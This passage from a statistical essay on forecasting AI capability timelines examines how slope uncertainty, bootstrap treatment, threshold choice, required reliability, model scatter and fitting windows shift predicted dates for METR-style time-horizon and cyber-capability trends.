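A forecaster who reports the mean of the date distribution will give a later date than one who reports the median. In the original example, the median is 3.5 years, but the mean is about 3.56 years because the late dates are further from the median than the early ones. For a small slope error, the mean exceeds the median by a fraction of roughly (s_b/b)², which here is 1.6%, or three weeks.

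When the slope's standard error is 0.75, the mean is no longer defined. Averaging only the dates within the next hundred years gives 4.4 years, and averaging those within a thousand years gives 4.6. Each further tenfold extension of the window adds about three months. The median stays at 3.5 years throughout, if lines that never cross count as infinitely late.

The mean has no limit because very long waits do not become rare fast enough. A wait longer than T years requires a positive slope smaller than 7/T. For a long wait, this is such a narrow range of slopes that its probability is roughly the width of the range multiplied by the probability density at zero:

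P(wait longer than T) ≈ (7/T) × density of the slope at zero

For long waits, the chance of waiting more than T years is proportional to 1/T, so the chance of waiting more than 200 years is half the chance of waiting more than 100. The mean wait is the area under the curve of this chance against T, and the area under 1/T is infinite. With a standard error of 0.75, the chance is about 0.11/T, so only 0.1% of the dates are more than a century away, but they are enough to make the mean infinite.

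The mean of D/b is undefined when the slope b is normally distributed, because a normal distribution has some density at zero. In the original example, zero is eight standard errors from the estimated slope, so no bootstrap of practical size would draw a slope near zero. Franz notes that in such cases analysts can cut off the distribution near zero and use the resulting "pseudo" mean. When zero is only two or three standard errors away, the average of 10,000 bootstrap dates is still finite, but it changes from one run to the next. A single resample with a slope of 0.001 puts the crossing 7,000 years away and raises the average by more than eight months.

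The same tail appears in a forecast of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes extremely fast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. In the simplest version of its equations, the time until the explosion is 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate and ε measures how strongly growth speeds up as capability increases. A positive ε guarantees an explosion, but a very small ε puts it far in the future.

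Li and colleagues proved that if ε could be arbitrarily close to zero, the chance of waiting longer than t falls as 1/t and the mean wait is infinite. This is true even when ε is restricted to positive values, for which an explosion is certain. In an example based on a published estimate of the returns to AI research, the median wait given a positive ε is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. The infinite mean comes entirely from not knowing ε. If ε is known, the chance of a long wait falls exponentially, even though research ideas still arrive at random times. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts of AI, but the same mathematics applies to a trend line with an uncertain slope.

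In 1967, Richard Krutchkoff proposed a calibration estimator that does have a finite mean squared error, obtained by swapping the axes. For AI forecasts, this would mean fitting release date against log horizon and reading the date directly from the line, with no division. Swapping the axes multiplies the time from the average release date to the crossing by the fit's R². With an R² of 0.96, as in METR's long trend, the five years in the example become 4.8, and the predicted crossing is in 3.3 years instead of 3.5.

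Krutchkoff's estimate is stable, but in effect it pulls the answer towards the values already in the data. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems*, Hoadley showed that it is the Bayesian answer under a particular informative prior for the unknown value. That prior is reasonable for a laboratory sample that resembles the calibration samples, but it is a poor assumption for a threshold that no model has reached, because the forecaster already knows that the crossing date is later than every release date in the fit.

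### Resamples that never cross

A bootstrap round with a flat or falling line has no future crossing date, and the computer program has to do something with it. When the slope's standard error is 1.10, this happens in 3.5% of rounds. The treatment of these rounds changes the result:

| Treatment of rounds that never cross | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as infinitely late | 3.5 years | 1.7 years upwards |
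| Drop them | 3.4 years | 1.6 to 25 years |
| Divide anyway and sort the results | 3.3 years | 12 years ago to 25 years from now |

The last treatment is an easy programming mistake to make. Dividing a positive distance by a negative slope gives a negative number of years, so the program assigns the earliest dates to the slowest trends.

Dropping the rounds whose lines never cross the threshold removes results only from the late end, so it makes every remaining percentile earlier. It is still the more tempting option, because it leaves only future dates. The effect grows with the share of rounds removed. With a standard error of 2, 16% of the lines never cross, and dropping them moves the median from 3.5 to 2.9 years and raises the chance of a crossing within five years from 62% to 73%. The 73% is the chance of a crossing within five years if the trend is rising at all, a condition that forecasts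 rarely include.

A reasonable argument for dropping rounds with a falling line is that nobody expects the best AI models to get worse, so such a line probably reflects a poor resample rather than a possible future. A Bayesian who gave negative slopes a prior probability of zero, and otherwise used a flat prior, would get the same result as dropping the rounds.

But dropping the negative slopes still leaves slopes so small that capability doubles only once a century, and anyone who finds a falling trend implausible should also doubt those. A log-normal prior for the slope would be more consistent, because its density falls to zero as the slope approaches zero, which makes very slow growth unlikely too. The mean date is then finite, and the forecaster has stated the assumption openly.

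These cases do occur with AI data, since Kwa's bootstrap on METR's private HCAST tasks, described earlier, produced some negative slopes. An 80% interval from such a bootstrap can still have a valid upper end if fewer than 10% of the rounds never cross the threshold and the program counts those rounds as late.

One of the four trend shapes in the Bayesian reanalysis levels off and almost never reaches a one-month horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* mentions this but leaves the shape out of its tables of crossing dates. The omission is understandable, because a mean date for the few draws that do cross would be misleading. But averaging the dates in those tables assumes that the trend does not level off below the threshold. A forecast should give the share of draws that never cross alongside the median date.

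### METR's interval is lopsided the other way

If slope errors are symmetric, an interval for the doubling time should extend further towards long values, for the same reason that the date interval does. But METR's interval, which runs from 166 to 240 days around 207 days, extends further towards short values. The table compares it with three other intervals for METR's data.

| Trend | Doubling time | Towards shorter | Towards longer | Slope, in doublings a year |
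|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original suite | 207 days | 41 days | 33 days | 1.76 (+0.44, −0.24) |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 36 days | 46 days | 2.21 (+0.62, −0.48) |
| Since 2023, newer suite | 131 days | 24 days | 30 days | 2.79 (+0.63, −0.52) |
| Bayesian straight line | 4.3 months | 0.6 months | 0.8 months | 2.79 (+0.45, −0.44) |

Three of the four doubling-time intervals have the expected shape. The long trend is the exception because its slope interval extends almost twice as far upwards as downwards, which more than cancels the effect of the division. With symmetric slope errors, an upper limit of 240 days would imply a lower limit of about 182 days, but the actual lower limit is 166 days.

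A bootstrap can produce this shape because the distribution of its slopes need not be symmetric. The steep slopes could come from either end of the trend. At the recent end, a resample that omits the long tasks a strong model fails can give that model a very long horizon. METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, extends 2.1 doublings above the estimate and only 1.4 below it. At the early end, GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is close to the length of the shortest tasks in the suite. A resample with few tasks that GPT-2 passes can push that horizon far below 2 seconds, which also makes the line steeper.

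The early end is the more likely explanation. The trends since 2023 leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and end with models whose horizons are harder to measure, yet their slope intervals are much less lopsided. GPT-2 also has more influence on the slope than any other model in the long trend. Another possible cause is that the bootstrap slopes are centered slightly above the original estimate. Percentile limits are taken from the resampled slopes, so this would make the interval look lopsided around 207 days even if those slopes were distributed symmetrically.

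The interval for the date has the same shape as the interval for the doubling time. The one-month threshold is 6.5 doublings above o3's horizon of 110 minutes, so a doubling time of 207 days puts the crossing 3.7 years after o3's release. Doubling times of 166 and 240 days put it at 3.0 and 4.3 years. The early side of this range is slightly longer than the late side, whereas in the running example the late side is longer.

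Errors in the level can also make the early tail longer. If a forecaster starts from Opus 4.5's measured horizon and assumes a 131-day doubling time, the interval for the horizon alone puts the crossing between nine months before the estimated date and six months after it. Kwa and colleagues combined all their sources of error and got a central estimate of mid-2029 for the long trend, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030, which is symmetric to the nearest half-year. (The paper's introduction gives the later end as mid-2031.) A forecaster who has the bootstrap results should therefore calculate a date from each resampled level and slope, rather than convert the published doubling-time interval into a symmetric slope error and assume the late tail is longer.

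## How the choice of threshold changes the date and its uncertainty

Two forecasters who agree about every model's score can still predict dates years apart if they choose different thresholds. On the time-horizon scale, each doubling of the threshold delays the predicted date by one doubling time. The intervals so far were calculated for a fixed threshold, so they don't include this disagreement.

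### Pass rates near 100%

A threshold on an ordinary benchmark usually starts as a pass rate, p, which the forecaster converts to logits with the same formula as the scores, ln(p/(1−p)). On a trend that rises 1.5 logits a year, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% delays the predicted date by about 0.5 years, and raising it from 90% to 99% delays it by about another 1.6 years.

| Threshold | Logit | Delay compared with 90% |
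|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | none |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0.5 years |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.6 years |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.1 years |

Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% takes more than twice as long as raising it from 90% to 95%, because the failure rate has to fall to a fifth of its value instead of half.

Broken tasks raise the effective threshold further. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model that scores 95% has passed 96.9% of the sound ones. This raises the threshold from a logit of 2.9 to 3.5 and makes the predicted crossing four months later.

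Converting a forecast from logits back into pass rates can make its interval look narrow when the pass rate is near 100%. Suppose the line predicts 4.6 logits for a certain date, give or take one logit. As a pass rate, this is 99.0%, with an interval from 97.3% to 99.6%. The interval extends only 1.7 points down and 0.6 points up, but the failure rate at its lower end is about seven times the failure rate at its upper end.

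On Ho and colleagues' ability scale, a model needs an ability of D + logit(p)/α to reach a pass rate of p on a benchmark of difficulty D, so the predicted date also depends on the steepness α. If α is 4, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% requires 0.6 more units of ability, which delays the date by 1.1 years at the recent rate of 0.55 units a year. If α is 2, the delay is 2.2 years.

### One month or 125 years

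Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for extrapolating to a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours. First, Richard Ngo argued in 2023 that an AI that could outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for each task would surpass humans at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees finish settling in and begin to produce value after about a month, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a company's context as they do.

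Neither reason justifies setting the threshold at exactly 167 hours, or one month of work. Ngo's AI outperforms most experts at work in general, while a model with a one-month horizon succeeds half the time on month-long software tasks. According to the article that Kwa and colleagues cite, settling into a job can take from a few weeks to more than a year. Raising the threshold from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, which moves the predicted date 15 months later at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

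The predicted date also depends on whose working time defines a one-month task. In METR's small test on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better. If the threshold is a month of an experienced maintainer's work, it corresponds to 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, and the predicted date moves 10 to 18 months later.

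Some forecasts use a far longer horizon. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build human-level AI. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimates that such an AI would need an 80% horizon of 125 years, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo estimates one year.

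A year here means a year of working time, so 125 years is about 250,000 hours, or 10.6 doublings above one month. The table applies both thresholds to the running example, in which today's level is 1.3 hours and the slope is 2 doublings a year. For simplicity, the calculations assume that errors in the level and slope are uncorrelated.

| | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 7 doublings | 17.6 doublings |
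| Crossing | in 3.5 years | in 8.8 years |
| Standard error from the level | 0.25 years | 0.25 years |
| Standard error from the slope | 0.44 years | 1.10 years |
| 95% interval | 2.7 to 4.8 years | 7.0 to 11.7 years |

The interval for the date of crossing the 125-year threshold is more than twice as wide. Nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty in the slope, because an error in the slope accumulates over the whole extrapolation.

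*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, shows the same pattern. For a straight-line trend and 50% success, the interval for the one-month crossing is 14 months wide. The interval for the 125-year crossing is 28 months wide, from June 2031 to October 2033, with a mean date of July 2032. The average release date in that fit is September 2024, so the second crossing is almost exactly twice as far from the center of the data as the first.

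This calculation assumes that a 125-year horizon has a definite meaning. METR doubts this even for a three-year horizon. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR's tasks cannot show which, because none involves working with a person over several exchanges.

### When the threshold is itself uncertain

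A forecaster who is unsure of the threshold can give it a standard error, just as the level and the slope have one. Suppose the threshold in the running example is one month, but the right value could be up to four times longer or shorter. If that is a 95% range, the standard error of the threshold is about one doubling. Dividing by the slope converts this to a standard error of 0.5 years in the date, as much as the level and slope contribute together.

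Adding the threshold's variance raises the variance of the distance from 0.25 to 1.25. The standard error of the date rises from 0.50 to 0.71 years, and Fieller's interval widens from 2.7–4.8 years to 2.3–5.2 years. Narrowing the part that comes from the threshold would take evidence about what models with different horizons can do in real jobs, not more tasks or more models.

Forecasters' thresholds can differ by much more than a factor of four. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's differ by a factor of 125, or seven doublings. At a doubling time of 4.5 months, a straight-line extrapolation would reach the higher threshold 31 months after the lower one. In the AI Futures Project's model, switching from the lower threshold to the higher delays the predicted date of the Automated Coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The delay is shorter because the model allows growth to speed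 up before the threshold.

Lifland attributes the disagreement mostly to Kokotajlo thinking that an Automated Coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it must do are shorter. They also count work done in parallel differently. A project that occupies 25 people for five years uses 125 years of labor, but no one on it works for more than five. METR describes the time horizon as a measure of serial labor, which would suggest counting the project as five years, but a model replacing the whole team would have to do all 125 years of work.

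Thresholds also change as forecasters see new models. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive. The same model also raised the measured trend, which shortened the remaining distance further. Adding the variances as above assumes that errors in the threshold and the trend are independent, so it would understate the uncertainty if forecasters often revise the two together.

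One way to avoid the problem is to forecast something closer to the outcome of interest. If good enough data existed, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers than pick a time horizon and guess what it implies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets its threshold on the share of AI research and development that AI can do. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Thresholds on these quantities are easier to interpret, but the quantities are harder to measure than benchmark scores.

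Forecasters who keep using time horizons can at least publish dates for several thresholds, or give one date and the delay added by each doubling of the threshold. Readers who think a one-month threshold is too short can then work out their own date. They cannot do this from a single interval that includes the forecaster's doubts about the threshold.

### Required reliability

A time-horizon threshold consists of a task length and a success rate. METR usually reports the 50% horizon, but few employers would give a model work that it fails half the time. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures are damaging or hard to detect.

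METR's success curve gives the time horizon at any success rate p. For rates above 50%, that horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by logit(p)/β doublings, where β is the curve's steepness. With METR's average β of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days, requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by about 2.3 doublings, which moves the predicted date back by about 300 days.

| Required success rate | Horizon shorter than at 50% | Delay in the crossing |
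|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 10 months |
| 90% | 13 times | 16 months |
| 95% | 30 times | 21 months |
| 98% | 90 times | 28 months |
| 99% | 200 times | 33 months |

Decent evidence supports the first row. The fivefold gap agrees with Kwa and colleagues' measurements. They also found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days, so raising the requirement to 80% shifted the trend line but barely changed its slope.

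The lower rows extend the curve to success rates that METR cannot measure, and their values depend heavily on β. For Opus 4.6, the standard fit gives a β of about 0.4 and a delay of 4.1 years for 99% reliability. Ignoring the model's failures on very short tasks raises β to 0.65 and shortens the delay to 2.5 years.

β may also be much lower for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected that by the end of 2026, models would have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expected their 90% horizons to be only hours or days. Going from a working year to a working day is eight doublings, which implies a β of less than 0.3. On such tasks, a forecast for 50% success would say little about when models become dependable.

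### A typical task or a random one

Moss points out that even "80% success on one-month tasks" has two meanings. It could mean an 80% chance of success on a one-month task of average difficulty, or on a one-month task chosen at random.

The two definitions differ because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are 2 logits easier than average for a model, and half are 2 logits harder. If the model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, it has a 97% chance on the easy tasks and a 35% chance on the hard ones, so it passes 66% of one-hour tasks on average. Hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, because a pass rate of 80% can rise by at most 20 points. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel and the two definitions agree.

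To pass 80% of random tasks, the model in this example needs a logit of 2.45 on a task of average difficulty, instead of 1.39. With a β of 0.6, this makes its 80% horizon 3.4 times shorter.

Moss found a much larger gap in METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives crossing dates under both definitions, for a straight line and two trends that can accelerate. The table shows the mean dates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

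| Threshold and trend | 80% on a typical task | 80% on a random task |
|---|---|---|
| One month, straight line | Feb 2029 (Jul 2028 – Oct 2029) | Oct 2030 (Dec 2029 – Oct 2031) |
| One month, quadratic | Feb 2028 (May 2027 – Feb 2029) | Jan 2029 (Dec 2027 – Aug 2030) |
| One month, power law | Apr 2028 (Aug 2027 – Jun 2029) | Jun 2029 (May 2028 – Feb 2031) |
| 125 years, straight line | Dec 2032 (Oct 2031 – Mar 2034) | Aug 2034 (Apr 2033 – Feb 2036) |
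| 125 years, quadratic | Feb 2030 (Aug 2028 – Jul 2032) | Dec 2030 (Feb 2029 – Dec 2033) |
| 125 years, power law | Sep 2030 (Feb 2029 – Jun 2033) | Sep 2031 (Sep 2029 – Mar 2035) |

On the straight line, the random-task date is 20 months later at both thresholds, because a fixed gap in horizons only shifts the line. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, 20 months is 4.7 doublings, or a factor of about 25, which matches the ratio of the two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the accelerating trends, the delay is 10 to 14 months because the doublings are faster by then.

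Moss first wrote that METR's published 80% horizons were roughly the typical kind, and so overstated what models could do by about a factor of ten. Thomas Kwa replied that they were closer to the random-task kind, because METR fits its curve to every attempt on every task near each length, whether hard or easy, without calculating an average difficulty. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed, because variation in difficulty makes METR's curve shallower and so the curve already allows for it. Moss accepted that the horizons were not the typical kind, but doubted that they were the random-task kind either, because METR does not explicitly average over the variation.

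Kwa and Barry have the better argument. The pass rate of a mixed group of tasks is an average over their difficulties, so a curve fitted to those results approximates the random-task success rate. METR's later comparison of curves supports this. One of its smoothing methods, which follows the average result on tasks of similar length, implies an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with about 70 minutes for the standard curve.

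Estimates of the horizons themselves differ more. For the newest model in Moss's chart at the time, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizons were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's was 42 minutes. Barry's Bayesian fit also used the random-task definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's. If that ratio holds for Opus 4.5, Barry's random-task horizon is about 17 times Moss's, a difference of nearly 18 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

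Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that no person had completed. Their lengths are rough estimates, and Moss's fit treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. This makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do, which shortens the random-task horizon. Barry measured the spread only on tasks that people had completed. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference, and said that 80% horizons would depend largely on prior assumptions until someone modeled the human times properly.

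The random-task dates in the table are therefore probably too late. With METR's fivefold gap between 50% and 80% horizons, the straight line would cross the threshold at 80% about ten months after it does at 50%, in mid-2029. That date may also be slightly late, because noise in task lengths shortens METR's 80% horizons. METR estimates that correcting for the noise would lengthen them by about 20%, which would move the date only five weeks earlier.

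### Dangerous capabilities

Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to measuring specific capabilities to decide which safeguards their models need. The developers' safety frameworks mostly describe the thresholds in words, such as the ability to give substantial help with a serious cyberattack. To forecast when a model will cross a threshold, someone has to translate the description into a task length, a success rate and a type of task.

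A threshold in hours is incomplete unless it also specifies the type of task, which can affect the predicted date as much as task length does. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. At 131 days per doubling, that gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings would delay the predicted date by about two years.

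Cyberattacks are the easiest dangerous capability to place on a time-horizon scale, because testers can time experts on hacking tasks and check automatically whether a model succeeded. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method with ten security professionals. The study found that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

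On that trend, a one-month horizon is 5.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6, or 33 months. On METR's software tasks, it is 3.8 doublings beyond the same model, or 16 months, so the two predicted dates are 17 months apart.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of cyber tasks and focuses on 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. A threshold of one 40-hour working week is 7.2 doublings above 16 minutes, so the revision moves the predicted crossing from 4.8 years after Sonnet 4.5 to 2.8 years after it.

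Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell how far ahead they were, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, so a 40-hour threshold is beyond what the tasks can measure.

These horizons also depend on AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per task. Without the limit, the models pass so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A real attacker could use more tokens, so a threshold for dangerous capability would also have to specify a token limit. If a higher limit made horizons four times longer, the trend would cross the threshold more than nine months earlier at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time.

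AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. These are closer to the descriptions in safety frameworks, and they need no extrapolation, since a model either completes the attack or fails. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the Wilson interval for the success rate on the first range runs from 31% to 83%, so it is unclear whether the model has crossed even a 50% threshold there.

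Both ranges simulate small networks without active defenders, and the attacker starts with access to them. AISI says its results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold or how well models would do against defended systems. A forecaster can calculate when the cyber trend reaches 40 hours, but no published evidence links that number or any other to the point at which a framework's safeguards should apply.

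## Why a doubling-time interval understates the uncertainty of a forecast

In the running example, the slope's interval of 1.5 to 2.5 doublings a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.8 to 7.9 months. This uncertainty alone moves the crossing date by about 0.86 years either way. The forecast would have no other error only if the forecaster knew today's level exactly, every model sat on the trend line, the threshold was beyond dispute, and progress kept its past pace for another three and a half years.

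### Scatter around the line

With enough past models, a forecaster could fix the trend line almost exactly and still not know how far the next model would fall from it. A prediction interval allows for this. For a line fitted by ordinary least squares to n models, the 95% prediction interval at date x extends this far on each side of the line:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

- s is the scatter, meaning the standard deviation of the models' distances from the line, in doublings.
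- x̄ is the average release date, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and that average.
- t is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's scatter around the line. Without it, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line itself. The 1/n accounts for error in the line's height at the average date, and the last term accounts for error in its slope.

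The table gives half-widths, in doublings, calculated from the formula for models released at even intervals over the past three years, with a scatter of 0.7 doublings.

| Models in the fit | Line, in 1 year | New model, in 1 year | Line, in 3.5 years | New model, in 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

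Scatter around the trend line matters most for short forecasts. In long forecasts, the error in the slope is so large that one model's departure from the line adds little. Having few models widens the forecast interval because the line is less certain and the critical value t is larger. It also makes s, the estimate of the scatter, less reliable. With seven models, the true scatter could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times s.

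The R² of 0.96 for METR's long trend and the release dates of its 12 frontier models imply a scatter s of about 0.75 doublings, so a typical model is a factor of 1.7 above or below the line. Part of this scatter is measurement error, which belongs in a forecast of when METR's chart will show a one-month horizon but not in a forecast of when a model will actually have one.

The formula also assumes that each model departs from the trend line independently, which is doubtful. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 was above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that independent scatter would put a model that far out only about once in 170 releases. Horizons have since grown faster than that trend, so most of o3's successors are above the line too.

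Suppose instead that 12 models come in four groups of three, that each group shares a training method, and that departures from the line have a correlation of 0.5 within a group. The 12 models then provide about as much information as six independent ones, and the standard error of the line is about 1.4 times what the formula gives.

Shared departures from the trend can improve a forecast for a near threshold, though. If today's best models are 0.7 doublings above the trend line and half of any departure disappears each year, next year's models should still be about 0.35 doublings above it. After 3.5 years, only about 0.06 doublings would remain. A forecast for a few months ahead should therefore start from the latest models, but a forecast for several years ahead gains little from doing so. If the departure does not fade at all, the trend itself has changed.

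### When the first model crosses

A fitted line crosses a threshold on a specific day, but developers release models only every few months. These gaps delay the first crossing by a model, because the line can pass the threshold well before the next release. Scatter around the line can make the first crossing earlier, since a model well above the line can cross before the line does.

Which effect is larger depends on how often new frontier models appear. The table assumes the running example's slope of 2 doublings a year and independent departures with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings.

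| A new frontier model every | Average date of the first crossing |
|---|---|
| month | 3 months before the line |
| 3 months | the same date as the line |
| 6 months | 2.5 months after the line |
| 12 months | 6 months after the line |

METR's newer suite has 11 record-setting models from March 2023 to November 2025, about one every three months. At that rate, the delay from waiting for the next release and the earlier crossings by models above the trend line cancel on average, but the first model can still cross the threshold up to about six months before or after the line does. If models share their departures from the line, frequent releases give fewer independent chances of an early crossing. With monthly releases, the average first crossing comes three months before the line's if the departures are independent, but two weeks after it if all models share one departure.

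Counting every release as another chance to cross the threshold early is a mistake if the trend line is fitted only to record-setting models. That line already follows the best of several models, so including the weaker ones counts the same advantage twice.

A model can cross a threshold earlier than the trend predicts, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with a ten-hour horizon. It came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon on METR's standard fit was 1.2 doublings higher. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have grown by only 0.6 doublings in that time, and would have taken about four months to reach ten hours. As the earlier corrections for noise suggest, though, some of the jump probably came from measurement noise.

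The date on a published chart can be later than the date a model first crossed the threshold. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon estimate. It also publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and the developer may have had the model for months by then. A forecast should therefore specify whether it predicts when the trend line, the first model inside a company, the first released model or the first published measurement will reach the threshold.

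### The doubling time depends on the window

METR has fitted its trend over several periods and on two task suites. The last column shows how long seven doublings would take at each rate.

| Model releases | Suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 | original | 207 days | 166 to 240 | 4.0 years |
| 2019 to 2025 | original | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.8 years |
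| 2023 to 2025 | original | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 3.2 years |
| 2023 to 2025 | newer | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 2.5 years |
| 2024 to 2025 | original | 109 days | none given | 2.1 years |
| 2024 to 2025 | newer | 89 days | none given | 1.7 years |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 110 days. Seven doublings at that rate take 2.1 years.

The original paper's doubling-time interval does not overlap the newer suite's interval for models since 2023. Both can be sound, because each describes the average pace over its own period, assuming a straight-line trend. Neither accounts for a different pace in another period. Changing the period used for the fit moves the predicted date of the seventh doubling by more than two years, while the original paper's interval gives a range of only about 1.4 years for that date.

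The obvious response is to use the most recent window, since recent progress ought to be the better guide to next year's. But short windows are unreliable. Kwa and colleagues have low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rests on seven models. Estimates for 2024 alone show the problem well:

- An early analysis by Kwa and colleagues, without the very short tasks, gave a doubling time of about three months.
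- Their finished task suite gave 143 days.
- ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days, compared with 135 days for 2025 up to August.

The estimates for the same year therefore differ by a factor of two. A forecaster who picks the starting point after seeing a bend in the chart will also tend to exaggerate the change, and an interval calculated as if the window had been fixed in advance will be too narrow.

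Some of the speed-up may come from how horizons are measured. The newer suite gives a faster trend partly because it changed the horizons of models already measured. According to METR, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Tom Cunningham of METR has also pointed out that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

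The 80% horizons also raise doubts about the recent trend in 50% horizons. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a blog post, estimated a 3.5-month doubling time for recent models at 50% success. A commenter replied that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lies roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Others took the difference between the 50% and 80% trends as a sign that noise had raised the recent 50% horizons, and linked to a METR researcher with a similar view.

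Measurement is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up. By November 2026, harder tasks and many more models were available, so a slower pace than in 2024 would have been visible, but the doubling time was still about half the long-run figure.

### Why the pace may change again

The blog post expected a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It argued that developers could quickly increase the computing power for this training while it was a small part of the total, but would have to slow down once it became a large part. The argument is reasonable, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, so the predicted timing was at best too early.

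Kwa and colleagues discuss the same possibility, that training models to act as agents gave a one-time boost from easy gains. They also mention that limits on computing power could slow the trend. Developers used at least 10,000 times as much computing power to train the leading models of early 2025 as to train GPT-2, and they may not be able to increase it by many more factors of ten in the next five years. Automation of AI research could instead speed up the trend, and Kwa and colleagues thought this automation would become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours.

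There is now some evidence that this automation has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

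In the running example, doubling the slope cuts the wait from 3.5 years to 1.75, and the interval for the speed-up gives a range of 1.2 to 2.7 years. That whole range is earlier than the central forecast. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations.

### Epoch's tests for acceleration

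Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures. These were the Epoch Capabilities Index (an ability scale of the kind Ho and colleagues built), the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code. On each measure, Epoch compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The comparison imitated real forecasting:

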